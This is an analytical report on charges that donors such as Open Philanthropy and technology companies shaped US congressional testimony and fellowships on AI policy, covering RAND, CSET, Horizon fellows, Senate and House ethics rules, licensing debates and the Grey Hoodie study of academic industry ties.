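A government review that can hold back a model comes close to a licence, though Alstott never used that word. He also said that AI models could already help non-state groups cause pandemics, but his written statement cites no study for this. Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

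Murdick, the head of CSET, sat on the same panel and gave nearly the opposite account of the biological threat. Murdick (2023), in *Written testimony of Dr. Dewey Murdick*, told the senators that coverage of chatbots helping amateurs to create pandemics "may exaggerate the threat". Anyone could already find laboratory protocols and YouTube tutorials, he wrote, so chatbots "at this stage" were a convenience. He called threats from superintelligent systems "nebulous". He and Alstott did agree that Congress should make DNA suppliers screen their orders. (Both were describing the models of 2023, and their disagreement doesn't settle what later models can do.)

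Politico said that Murdick had testified alongside Alstott "on AI's long-term risks", which describes his testimony poorly. Three months earlier, in another *Written Testimony of Dr. Dewey Murdick*, Murdick (2023) had talked to the House Science Committee mostly about education, immigration and training people to work with AI. On licensing, he asked how Congress could avoid regulatory capture by large companies.

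On 8 March 2023, before RAND received the April gift, Matheny warned senators about AI-designed biological weapons and proposed tracking high-performance chips. His June requests were more specific and more demanding, but they grew out of the March ones. This timing shows that he did not begin raising the danger only after RAND received the money. It doesn't rule out all influence by Open Philanthropy, which had funded CSET under Matheny from 2019.

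The most awkward evidence for RAND is an email that Alstott sent on 19 April 2023 to members of the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic group that eBay founder Pierre Omidyar established. FCW's *AI/ML advancements outpacing federal policies, cyber experts warn* (2023) reported that Matheny told a Senate panel the same day that large models posed "grave risks". Alstott's email contained a detailed licensing proposal. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties, that it was "not a RAND report", and that recipients should keep it and his name off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email to Politico and said that Alstott wanted discretion because the document was unfinished. That is a normal reason for not circulating a draft, but by his own account Alstott had already shared this one with congressional staffers before outsiders could criticise it.

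### University scientists

Some of the best-known warnings came from university scientists. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and Yoshua Bengio, a deep-learning pioneer at the University of Montreal, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in July 2023. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, spoke that October at one of the AI Insight Forums, private meetings that Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer held with experts and executives.

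Russell founded Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. Politico reported in *DC vs. Silicon Valley* at the end of 2023 that Open Philanthropy gave the centre $5.5 million in 2016 and another $11 million later. The centre also receives money from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks and gets part of its money from Elon Musk's foundation. At least two of the centre's funders therefore shared Russell's concerns and had a stake in how seriously Congress took those concerns.

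Russell, however, held his views before Open Philanthropy began its work on AI safety in 2015. In the spring of 2014, he and Tegmark wrote a newspaper article with the physicists Stephen Hawking and Frank Wilczek, saying it would be a grave mistake to dismiss highly intelligent machines as science fiction. Open Philanthropy's money can't have caused Russell's belief, but it may well have given him the staff, students and standing that make a witness easy to find. Roel Dobbe, a systems-safety researcher who studied at Berkeley, told Politico that money from technology billionaires had supercharged the spread of effective-altruist ideas there. He now avoids the phrase "AI safety" for his own work because he considers it tainted.

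Tegmark is closer to a funder than a recipient. As co-founder and president of the Future of Life Institute, he helps set the agenda that critics would otherwise accuse him of following. A senator who heard both him and Russell might have counted them as two independent experts without knowing that Tegmark's institute supported Russell's centre. The two had agreed since at least 2014, so the grant probably didn't produce their agreement, but a committee would still want to know about it.

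Bengio says he began to worry seriously about losing control of AI only in early 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. A critic who attributes this change to money would have to find a grant whose timing fits, and then explain why it matters more than the obvious alternative, that an expert on neural networks was surprised by how well they had begun to work.

### The charge, step by step

Critics rarely set out the whole charge in one place. Put together, it runs roughly as follows:

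1. Open Philanthropy has an agenda for AI policy.
2. It pays these experts or their institutions.
3. Their testimony follows its agenda.
4. Lawmakers do not know about the money.
5. So lawmakers should discount the testimony.

Open Philanthropy says publicly that it wants governments to take catastrophic risk seriously. Critics think this is the wrong priority. Deborah Raji told Politico that focusing on catastrophe would steer lawmakers away from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy, and towards "fundamentally inappropriate" policies. Suresh Venkatasubramanian called that focus "speculative science fiction", and asked how likely the predicted disasters were and how anyone knew.

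Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that it also funds many people who "don't particularly share our concerns around catastrophic risks". Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, added that critics had called its pandemic work speculative too, until COVID arrived. He argued that data on disasters that have not yet happened will always be scarce, and that this is no reason to dismiss them. Neither man denied that the funder has an agenda. Berger is right that scarce data is no reason to dismiss a risk, but the funder's being right about pandemics is only weak evidence that it is right about AI.

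Some critics use the word "agenda" to accuse the funder of wanting to enrich AI companies in which its donors have invested. Dustin Moskovitz did hold shares in Anthropic. But a critic can believe that Open Philanthropy is wholly sincere and still object to its influence, and that objection is stronger because it doesn't depend on anyone's secret motives.

Nobody seriously disputes that the payments were made, but critics are sometimes unclear about who received them. The gifts to RAND and CSET went to the institutions, and Politico did not report that any of the three witnesses took a personal fee from Open Philanthropy. Their conflict of interest was like that of a laboratory head when a single foundation pays for the staff. It was serious for Murdick, whose whole centre relied on one donor, and milder for Alstott, whose employer had many other sponsors.

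The evidence is mixed on whether funding influences testimony. RAND's proposals plainly fit the funder's concerns. Its spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, said that "strict guidelines" stop any funder from influencing RAND's analysis, and that the grants did not affect its recommendations. CSET's Tessa Baker claimed "complete and independent discretion" over its research and recommendations, and noted that some of its researchers emphasise harms that AI is already causing. Any think tank would say this, whether or not it were true. Murdick's Senate testimony is better evidence of CSET's independence, because he played down one of the funder's main fears even though he had the most to lose by annoying it.

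The best evidence on the critics' side comes from outside the AI hearings. Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher at Rutgers University, told Politico that her superiors at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had repeatedly pressed researchers to focus on "global catastrophic biological risks", explicitly to win more Open Philanthropy grants. She is more persuasive than the anonymous researchers in the same article because she spoke under her own name and from her own experience, though their reason for anonymity, fear of losing funding, is telling.

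A spokesperson for the center answered that its work on large-scale biological threats "long predated" the first grant, in 2016, and that Open Philanthropy had never funded it to study existential risks. The point about timing is fair, but the second point partly misses Connell's complaint, which was about catastrophic risks. A pandemic can be catastrophic without threatening human existence. Her account shows how a funder could shape a research programme without asking anyone to lie, but she couldn't say whether the same thing happened at RAND or CSET.

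The funder publishes the dates and amounts of its grants, which is at odds with Venkatasubramanian's remark to Politico that "It's all kind of hidden" and with Fortune's (2023) description of the funder as "covertly wielding influence". CNAS also names all of its donors on its website each year, according to CNAS (2023), so a congressional aide could have found most of these facts in an afternoon.

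But senators do not usually look up a witness's donors. Neither Alstott's written statement nor Murdick's mentions Open Philanthropy, and the Senate did not require that. In its standard footnote, RAND promises to disclose who paid for its published research, then adds that testimony "is not a research publication". A senator who read that footnote could easily be reassured without learning who the donors were. The critics are wrong to say that the experts' institutions hid the grants, but right that the witnesses did not tell the senators about them.

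Even if all four premises were true, it isn't obvious how much weight the testimony should lose. Another study by researchers with Open Philanthropy funding suggested that language models could greatly help people make bioweapons. Raji objected that all of the information was "stuff that you can literally Google". Murdick, a well-placed witness, had made essentially the same argument to the Senate. A senator who ignored every expert with Open Philanthropy money would have dismissed Murdick's doubts along with Alstott's warnings.

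It would have been more useful to ask Alstott for his evidence that existing models could already help cause a pandemic, and then ask Murdick why he disagreed. Knowing about the grants gives a senator good reason to ask such questions but doesn't answer them.

### Whether licensing helps or burdens the leading companies

If licensing would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from competitors, experts who recommend it are helping those companies, whatever the experts' motives. This is why much of the argument about funding becomes an argument about licensing.

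Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, put the idea on Congress's agenda in September 2023. Their framework called for a new federal body to license work on models like OpenAI's GPT-4 and on high-risk uses such as face recognition, according to WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023). To get a licence, a company would have to test its models for potential harm before release and report what went wrong afterwards.

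Like Raji, Venkatasubramanian feared that leading AI firms would become entrenched, and said that limits on who may build "risky" AI would favour them. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* compares a licence to a "golden ticket" and uses the history of radio-spectrum licences to argue that licensing alone protects the public poorly.

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay from the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, makes a deeper version of the objection. It argues that nobody can guarantee that users will do no harm with a general-purpose model, any more than with a computer or a pen. The only way to prevent misuse is therefore to keep people from using the model directly and offer them a restricted service, such as ChatGPT. The companies that run these services keep full access for themselves, so if AI becomes extremely powerful,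 they do too. On this argument, even a free licence would concentrate power.

Levine replied that such rules would burden the largest companies and spare smaller developers, and Alstott's proposal fits that description. The proposed threshold of 10^26 operations was several times more than any training run had used by September 2023, so it would have covered no existing model.

Invented numbers help show where the two sides disagree. Suppose a licence costs $5 million in tests and paperwork. That adds 0.5% to the bill for a company that spends $1 billion on training a model, and would add 10% for a start-up that spends $50 million. But if the start-up's model is below the threshold, it pays nothing, and Levine is right. Raji is right if the start-up then raises enough money to train a model above the threshold. It now has to satisfy a regulator for the first time, and perhaps wait for months,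 while its established rivals already have their licences and know the regulator's staff. So a threshold can protect small developers and still make it harder for one of them to become large. How much harder depends on the cost and speed of approval, which the senators' outline could not settle.

The companies were divided over regulation. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, urged Congress to license advanced AI, but Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed the idea in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners". Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* later reported that IBM and Meta were leading a campaign against strict rules, with the chipmaker Nvidia among their allies. Large companies evidently didn't all expect to profit from regulation. Still, Matheny had told the House in June that many AI firms were asking for oversight partly because "it's good for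 business". He meant that safe products win customers' trust, but a critic could quote the remark as an admission that the firms were acting out of self-interest.

The economist Robin Hanson, a former effective altruist, gave Politico an explanation that does not depend on greed. He said many effective altruists are "not that eager" to reduce concentration in the industry because they think a few closely watched developers are safer than many unwatched ones. If he is right, they see concentration as a drawback but accept it, and the disagreement, which a list of donors cannot resolve, is about whether widely available models are more dangerous than a handful of powerful firms.

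Some people who worried about advanced models did not want to start with licences. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a policy paper from July 2023, presents licensing as one option if voluntary certification fails, and warns against overregulation. In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) proposed simple registration as the first step. The government would learn who was building what but would have no power to refuse permission, so registration would be a much weaker barrier to newcomers than licensing.

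### The House Science Committee's letter to NIST

On 14 December 2023, six members of the House Science Committee wrote to the director of NIST about its new AI Safety Institute. *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, 2023) names three Democrats (Zoe Lofgren, Haley Stevens and Foushee) and three Republicans (Frank Lucas, Mike Collins and Jay Obernolte). Their letter was about the quality of research and how NIST chose whom to fund, though people sometimes cite it as a bipartisan rebuke to researchers with effective-altruist money.

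The House members complained that findings in AI safety were "often self-referential" and lacked the benefit of outside experts' criticism. Researchers in the field disagreed about its scope and definitions. Good tests for successive generations of language models could take years to develop, and the members did not want NIST to rush. They told the agency to hold AI safety researchers to the same standards as other recipients of federal money, and asked for a briefing on how it would award grants. According to Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding*, they also worried about evaluation methods that lacked validity and about research that companies kept secret. The article doesn't mention RAND or Open Philanthropy.

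In Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, a spokeswoman for Lucas said that NIST staff had told the committee on 2 November of plans to fund two outside groups without any apparent competition. NIST then failed to mention these plans at a public session on 17 November and at a briefing for congressional staff on 11 December. The letter names neither group, but two anonymous sources, an AI researcher and a policy professional at a large technology company, told Politico that one was RAND. Lucas's spokeswoman would neither confirm nor deny it.

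The same sources said that RAND's ties to Open Philanthropy troubled members and staff of the committee. That may be true, but the claim concerns private opinions, and one of the two sources worked for a company with its own interest in AI rules. The letter's only visible link to RAND is a footnote that cites a RAND report on AI and biological risk as an example of work that had not gone through academic peer review. That criticism of the report would apply equally if the federal government had paid for it. NIST answered that it was exploring a competitive process and had made no decisions.

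The members' complaint about quality is also harder to dismiss than the one about donors, because RAND can't answer it by pointing to its ethics rules and has to show outside experts its methods and data. Rumman Chowdhury had testified beside Matheny in June and told the House that "we are so far away from a Terminator". She welcomed the letter as a sign that Congress had begun to see how much measurement matters.

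The institute continued after the dispute. MeriTalk reports that the Trump administration renamed it CAISI and changed its mission, and that Obernolte, one of the six signatories, is now preparing a bill to write the institute into law.

### The charge after 2023

The next congressional letter was openly about money. On 13 September 2024, Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), wrote to Matheny about RAND's part in drafting President Biden's executive order on AI. He demanded that RAND explain its role, list its relevant federal grants, and identify any staff paid by other organisations. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) had summarised Politico's reporting on RAND's involvement the previous December.

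Cruz put Open Philanthropy's support for RAND's AI work at $16 million, the sum of its two AI gifts in 2023. Politico reported a similar figure, more than $15 million, but reached it by adding the first of those gifts to the biosecurity money. Cruz also wrongly called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning Anthropic and OpenAI. Moskovitz and Tuna supply most of its money, and neither company controls it.

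According to Cruz, the executive order "captures all six" of the measures that Alstott had requested in the Senate. That seems to overstate the match. By Cruz's own description, the order made companies send records and safety evaluations to the government, while Alstott had wanted independent reviewers to assess the most advanced models and unsafe models to be held back. The overlap is still large enough to show that RAND's advice mattered. It doesn't show whether Open Philanthropy's money shaped that advice, because RAND staff who had reached the same view with federal money would have sent the White House the same draft.

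RAND continued to testify about advanced AI under the next administration. In March 2025, its researcher Jim Mitre told the Senate Armed Services Committee that artificial general intelligence might suddenly produce a "decisive wonder weapon", for example in cyberspace (The Washington Times, 2025).

In April 2026 the Washington Examiner revived the charge against CSET. The Examiner had obtained documents showing that Matheny, while serving in the Biden White House, hired Benjamin Buchanan from CSET to work on AI policy. Buchanan later helped design limits on chip exports to China, which Anthropic supported. Georgetown kept paying his salary, and the federal government reimbursed the university every month. Buchanan said that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff.

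The Washington Examiner conceded that these ties do not show donors dictating anyone's opinions, since donors often choose people who already agree with them. It added that some critics think this still makes wealthy donors' preferences more prominent in policy debates. The records of Matheny and Russell fit the explanation that donors chose them for their existing views better than the idea that either man sold his opinion.

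## Congressional advisers paid by outside funders

Open Philanthropy's money also reached congressional fellows, temporary advisers who work in congressional offices while an outside body pays their salaries. Unlike a witness, who speaks on the record for an hour or two, a fellow may spend a year or more working mostly in private, briefing a senator, helping to draft bills and suggesting whom a committee should hear.

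### The rules for fellows

In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Politico wrote that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay fellows on Capitol Hill, and later articles repeated this. The act clearly covers fellows in executive agencies, but it may not cover a senator's office. The regulations in eCFR's *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* list the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office among the bodies that can take part, but not the House or the Senate. They also allow "similar agencies" of the legislative branch if the government's personnel office approves them. Congressional offices seem to rely mainly on an exception in their own ethics rules.

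Both chambers forbid "unofficial office accounts", meaning private money or services that support official work. The House adopted its ban in 1977, after a commission concluded that private corporations and businessmen should not pay for the House's official business. The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) treats free labour like cash, but it exempts fellowships that mainly educate the fellow and give special interests no undue advantage. The Senate has a similar exception. According to the Senate Ethics Committee's *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts*, the supervising senator must judge whether a programme is mainly educational.

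AI fellowships don't fit this exception well, because offices want the fellows for what they already know. In October 2026, apparently no House member employed anyone to work only on AI, according to Irwin's *Is a new job in Rep. Moran’s office a sign Congress is staffing up?* (2026). Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, was about to become the first to do so.

The sponsor normally selects and pays the fellows, and the congressional office decides whether to take one and directs the fellow's work. House members may approve the fellows who join their offices but may not raise money for a programme that places fellows there.

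Both chambers also limit what a fellow may work on. A House office should not give a fellow duties that benefit the sponsor, directly or indirectly, except by broadening the fellow's knowledge. In the manual's example, the House Science Committee may accept a scientist for a year while her pharmaceutical company pays her salary, if she stays away from legislation that would directly benefit the company.

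In its guidance, the Senate Ethics Committee says that a fellow funded primarily by "a single company, individual, or industry" may not work on issues related to that funder's interest. Elsewhere in the guidance, the committee states the ban without the word "primarily", an important difference for a programme with many donors.

The guidance in both chambers leaves open whether an "interest" has to be financial. A drug company has a clear financial interest in a bill on drug prices. A foundation that wants safety rules for AI earns nothing from them, but it may care about the outcome just as much. If policy goals count as interests, a fellow with such a funder could hardly work on AI at all. Otherwise, the rule barely restricts fellows whose funders seek policy changes rather than profit.

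Rule 41 in the U.S. Senate's *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress* requires a supervisor to report who pays a fellow and how much, once the fellow has served for more than four weeks. The supervisor reports at the start, every quarter and at the end. A fellow who works full-time for more than 90 days must also agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct. The House requires no such report. Its manual recommends that offices ask fellows to promise good conduct, and states that the House technically can't enforce its rules against people it does not employ.

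| Duty | House witness | Senate witness | House fellow | Senate fellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public report naming a private payer | No | No | No | Yes, with the amount |
| Public report of related federal money | Yes | No | No | No |
| Limit on work that serves the funder | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Written promise to follow the ethics code | No | No | Recommended | Yes, after 90 days full-time |

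The Senate asks more about a fellow's funding than a witness's, while the House does the reverse. Witnesses may argue openly for their funder's cause, but fellows are supposed to work for the office, which is a good reason to hold them to stricter rules.

Compliance in the Senate has been poor. *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*, by the watchdog POGO, examined 442 reports from April 2016 to July 2018 and found that about 14% did not name the source of the fellow's income. It also checked the alumni directory of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which helps place scientists in government. Of the 230 Senate placements listed for 2008 to 2018, only 30% had both required forms on file. Anyone who wanted to read the forms had to visit the Senate's records office.

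Even a correctly completed form may not show the original source of a fellow's funding. POGO cites an institute that sent four fellows to Congress and whose sponsors included Coca-Cola and the American Petroleum Institute. The fellows' forms listed the institute, as the rule requires, but no one had to disclose its sponsors. A Horizon fellow's form could likewise list Horizon but not its donors.

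### Horizon's start and its fellows in 2023

The Horizon Institute for Public Service grew out of a fellowship named after Open Philanthropy. Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* records an award of $2,869,940 in January 2022 to train the first cohort and place its members in AI or biosecurity policy jobs. Open Philanthropy recommended grants to the fellows and to some of their hosts. Open Philanthropy's list of hosts includes the Brookings Institution, the Pentagon, a Senate Commerce subcommittee and the Center for Democracy and Technology. The last is the civil-liberties group whose witness sided mostly with Venkatasubramanian in March 2023, so the money did not go only to organisations that stressed catastrophe.

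Horizon's founders ran the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy until they set up their own organisation. Levine, the funder's spokesman, said that even during that period Open Philanthropy "did not play an active role in screening ...".

Politico reported that by October 2023 Horizon had fellows in some of the offices that mattered most for AI legislation. Schumer's three main partners on AI, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal, who co-wrote the licensing framework, did too, and his fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Politico also found current or former fellows at the House Science and Senate Commerce committees, in three government departments, and at RAND and CSET. Photographs taken inside the closed AI Insight Forum that September showed at least two Horizon fellows, from Rounds's and Heinrich's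 offices.

Horizon and Open Philanthropy said they did not screen candidates for beliefs about long-term AI risk. Politico found a document, last updated in August 2022, in which Open Philanthropy said the programme would consider people who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks" and in the long-term effects of technology. That wording no longer appeared on Horizon's fellowship page.

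The same document said that the programme valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect candidates to share any particular worldview, so it doesn't prove that anyone rejected applicants for their opinions. But such an advertisement attracts people who already agree with the funder, even if the selection is perfectly fair. Whether removing the sentence was a sincere change of policy or just public relations is unclear from Politico's reporting.

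### Objections and replies

Tim Stretton, who directs POGO's work on congressional oversight, told Politico that fellows should not work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests, or draft laws that might benefit their backers. Open Philanthropy had written on a web page that fellows would be involved in "drafting legislation" and "educating members and colleagues". Stretton concluded that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress" and called this a conflict of interest.

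His first point is stronger than his conclusion. Open Philanthropy was a grantmaker with links to AI companies, and few of the fellows came from those companies, though Blumenthal's did. But Open Philanthropy clearly had policy interests in AI, and Stretton's rule would apply to it even if Moskovitz had never invested in Anthropic.

Lazzaro (2023) blurred the same distinction a few days later in a Fortune newsletter, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. The newsletter described the fellowships as "Silicon Valley forces" trying to sway officials from the inside, then cited the nearly $69 million that five technology companies had spent on federal lobbying in 2022. Those companies were lobbying for themselves, and some would soon oppose the kind of AI rules that Open Philanthropy's grantees wanted.

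Stretton anticipated the objection that it is wasteful to bring an expert to Congress and then keep her away from her own subject. In *POGO Calls on Congress to Add Safeguards to Congressional Fellowship Programs*, Stretton told a House committee that the programmes exist to educate fellows, not to give offices free labour. POGO ran a small fellowship in 2018 and 2019. It published each stipend, made fellows agree not to work on anything that would benefit POGO, and talked with them only about pay and administration. These safeguards are easier for a watchdog whose fellows can do useful work on many subjects than for a programme that recruits people to work on AI.

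David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, objected to the use of an intermediary. He thought it suggested an attempt to hide the programme's ties to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism or AI companies. He compared it to a hypothetical case in which a pro-Israel lobby funded foreign-policy experts for congressional offices through a separate foundation. "There should be full disclosure of where these folks are coming from," he said.

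The charge of masking goes too far, since Open Philanthropy had published the first grant with the fellows' names and hosts, and Horizon listed its fellows online. But Skaggs had a point about the later funding. Levine would not say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on the fellows since that grant, saying the figure was "in flux". Horizon's executive director, Remco Zwetsloot, did not answer when Politico asked what share of its money still came from Open Philanthropy.

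Zwetsloot said that Horizon now operated independently, that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals", and that its fellows disagreed about existential risk. He also said that Horizon did not direct fellows to particular offices. He would have preferred Congress to have its own permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists could not overpower it, and he hoped that programmes like his would become unnecessary.

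The offices mostly answered that elected members make the decisions. Blumenthal's spokesperson said that the senator reached his own policy positions, but would not say whether the fellow was helping with the licensing plan. Heinrich's office said that its fellow always worked under senior staff, and the House Science Committee gave a similar answer. Young's fellow had "limited involvement" in AI and worked mainly on biotechnology. A Senate Commerce aide said that the committee's fellow, whom it had since hired, had worked largely on matters related to the CHIPS and Science Act, a law on semiconductors and research. Rounds's office did not reply.

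Supervision limits what a fellow can do alone, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest. A senator who makes every decision may still depend heavily on how one adviser explains an unfamiliar technology and describes the choices.

### The later report on export controls

After August 2025, the Washington Examiner covered Horizon again in *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. By the Examiner's count, Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Others had gone to the White House, the Defense and Commerce departments, and think tanks including the conservative Heritage Foundation.

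The article focused on limits on selling advanced chips to China, which many effective altruists support. Horizon wrote in a profile of one fellow that she had worked at the House Foreign Affairs Committee "supporting export controls". That might mean she argued for them, or only that she did staff work on a subject the committee handles. In 2026 a fellow from another programme, TechCongress, was also working on export controls for that committee's majority.

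The Examiner's other example was Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican. While a Horizon fellow worked in his office, it wrote letters with Elizabeth Warren's office about the chipmaker Nvidia's relationship with China. Banks later introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. His office did not say whether the fellow had helped with the bill. The timing is consistent with the fellow's involvement, but many China hawks supported such controls without any help from Horizon.

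Horizon told the Examiner that it took no policy positions, its fellows and donors spanned the ideological spectrum, and host organisations decided what fellows worked on. A source close to the institute said some fellows had published essays criticising apocalyptic arguments about AI and burdensome regulation. These essays are better evidence of ideological diversity than Horizon's assurances because anyone can read them.

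### Horizon's size and funders

In July 2026, Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* advertised a community of more than 100 fellows and alumni, with placements of up to two years. Horizon reported in its review of 2025 that its programmes had helped over 150 people move into technology policy in three years, according to Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*.

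Horizon's funding has also grown. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $30.1 million in grants from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024, based on tax filings. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, gave $11.8 million of this in 2023, or about 39%. Another $14 million came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which don't have to name the donors whose money they pass on. These figures therefore don't show who supplied nearly half of the total, though Horizon may well have many donors, as it says.

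The Senate's rule about fellows with one main funder may have applied to Horizon's first cohort, which apparently depended on Open Philanthropy. The rule would seem to have barred those fellows from AI work in the Senate if it treats a couple and their foundation as one individual and counts either the couple's policy goals or their Anthropic shares as an interest. By 2024 the known share of Horizon's funding from Good Ventures was below half, so the stricter version of the ban, which omits "primarily", would matter more. Neither Politico nor the Examiner reported that the Senate Ethics Committee had ruled on the question.

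### Programmes with other backers

Both Levine and Zwetsloot defended Horizon by pointing to TechCongress and AAAS, which also place fellows in Congress. The comparison is useful if one asks whether each programme's funder has a stake in the bills the fellow works on, and whether the public can see it. Horizon's largest known funder clearly has such a stake, and the public can see only part of Horizon's funding.

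The AAAS programme's funders have the most direct commercial stake. Politico reported in December 2023 that technology companies supported its cohort of AI fellows in Congress. A company that sells AI can gain or lose money from almost any AI bill, and under the Senate's rule, several such companies count as one "industry". If they supplied most of the cohort's money, its fellows should not have worked on AI bills in the Senate. The AAAS example is a poor defence of Horizon because it shows only that other programmes have similar conflicts.

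AAAS arranges a half-day session for its congressional fellows, usually with staff from both ethics committees. But listing AAAS as the source of a fellow's pay can obscure the real funder. Stretton described a fellow who listed AAAS when the money came from IEEE-USA, an engineers' organisation with its own policy aims.

TechCongress publishes more about its fellows' work. *Where They're Serving* lists 15 fellows for 2026, with each one's office and subjects. Eight work for Democrats, six for Republicans and one for the House Appropriations Committee. Nine cover AI, including one who works for Rounds, who had a Horizon fellow in 2023. Readers can see which fellows might affect an AI bill, but the announcement does not identify who pays them.

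TechCongress and AAAS get some of their money from Horizon. Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists grants from Horizon of $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to AAAS. These grants are small compared with Horizon's own budget and do not show that it controls either programme, but they do mean that the three are not fully independent of one another. A critic who wants to trace Open Philanthropy's money would therefore have to look beyond Horizon's own fellows.

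The R Street Institute's *Congressional Fellowship in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* offers existing House and Senate staff six Thursday evenings of drinks and discussion in the summer of 2026. Participants keep their congressional salaries, so they are not fellows in the sense used here, and they risk no income by disagreeing with R Street.

R Street has a stake in AI policy, and it openly promises a "market-oriented lens" and a discussion of the "pitfalls of picking winners and losers". The public can read the syllabus, but the sessions are off the record, and the page names neither participants nor funders. Six evenings presumably give R Street much less influence than placing a fellow in a senator's office for a year would. But the participants are permanent staff, who may be writing AI bills long after a fellow has left.

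### Whether a fellow has changed a bill or a witness list

The clearest evidence that fellows work on bills their sponsors care about comes from energy policy. In 2016 Senator Lisa Murkowski publicly thanked a fellow for working "day and night" on a large energy bill. The American Nuclear Society had paid him $60,000 that year and endorsed the bill, which would have helped companies test experimental reactors at government sites. He had written on the society's blog that he was working on the bill and some of its amendments.

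POGO called this an apparent conflict of interest and an apparent breach of Senate rules, but did not claim that the society had used him to manipulate the bill. It was unclear which sections he had worked on. The bill never became law, and its nuclear provisions might have been the same without him.

There is less evidence about AI fellows. The two newspapers established where fellows worked, what some of them worked on and which bills their employers introduced, but did not identify any clause that a Horizon fellow wrote or any witness that a fellow chose. Proof would probably have to come from successive drafts, internal emails or a colleague's account, which offices rarely publish.

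Fellows may have more influence after the fellowship ends. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an assessment for donors, says every fellow who had finished by then had stayed in policy or public service. Once a congressional office hires a former fellow, it pays the salary itself and the reports under Rule 41 stop. The funder no longer controls that person's income, but it helped decide who got the experience that led to the job.

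The House Science Committee is the most suggestive case of a fellow possibly influencing a witness list. It had a Horizon fellow in 2023, and Matheny, who sat on Horizon's advisory board at one point, testified to the committee that June. But the fellow may not have arrived by then, and Matheny was an obvious person to invite because he had already testified to two Senate panels that spring. The committee also invited Rumman Chowdhury, who played down the Terminator scenario. That December, its leaders from both parties sent NIST their letter complaining about the quality of AI safety research, which would be odd if the fellow was steering the committee towards Open Philanthropy's views.

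## The charge of industry money behind present-harms and anti-regulation experts

Technology companies also support academics who advise Congress, through research grants, salaries and shares. Critics allege conflicts of interest in two groups of experts who want nearly opposite things from lawmakers. Present-harms researchers ask for binding rules on companies, and critics point mainly to their industry grants and past jobs. Anti-regulation experts ask Congress to hold back, and several held posts at AI companies or investment firms when they gave that advice.

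### The Grey Hoodie study

Many accusations against academics who study the social effects of AI go back to a single count in *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), which looked at the computer science departments of Stanford, Berkeley, Toronto and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The title alludes to Project Whitecoat, a tobacco-industry scheme to recruit scientists, some of whom might testify against rules on second-hand smoke.

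The two researchers listed all 267 tenure-track research professors and searched their websites and CVs. Professors counted as AI ethics researchers if they had published at least one paper on the ethics or social impact of AI between January 2015 and April 2020. The researchers then checked whether any of 14 large technology companies had ever given the professor a grant or award, paid for any part of their graduate or postdoctoral training, or employed them, even as an intern or consultant. They recorded each answer as yes, no or unknown, and took a published CV that listed no company money as a no.

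| Professors | Company grant or award (yes / no / unknown) | Share of known cases | Any company tie (yes / no / unknown) | Share of known cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science (267) | 77 / 72 / 118 | 52% | 125 / 23 / 119 | 84% |
| AI (135) | 48 / 35 / 52 | 58% | 75 / 10 / 50 | 88% |
| AI ethics (49) | 19 / 14 / 16 | 58% | 32 / 1 / 16 | 97% |

The 97% figure means 32 of the 33 ethics researchers whose histories were known. Another 16 had unknown histories, so the true share among all 49 could be from 65% to 98%. The figure also counts a student internship the same as a large current grant. For grants and awards alone, the possible range is 39% to 71%. Ethics researchers were no more likely than other AI researchers to have received a grant or award, so companies don't seem to have singled them out.

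Abdalla and Abdalla did not separate money that came before a paper from money that came after it, or compare the conclusions of funded and unfunded professors. Their definition also includes any catastrophic-risk researcher with one qualifying paper. The study therefore can't show how much company money went to present-harms researchers, or what effect it had on their opinions.

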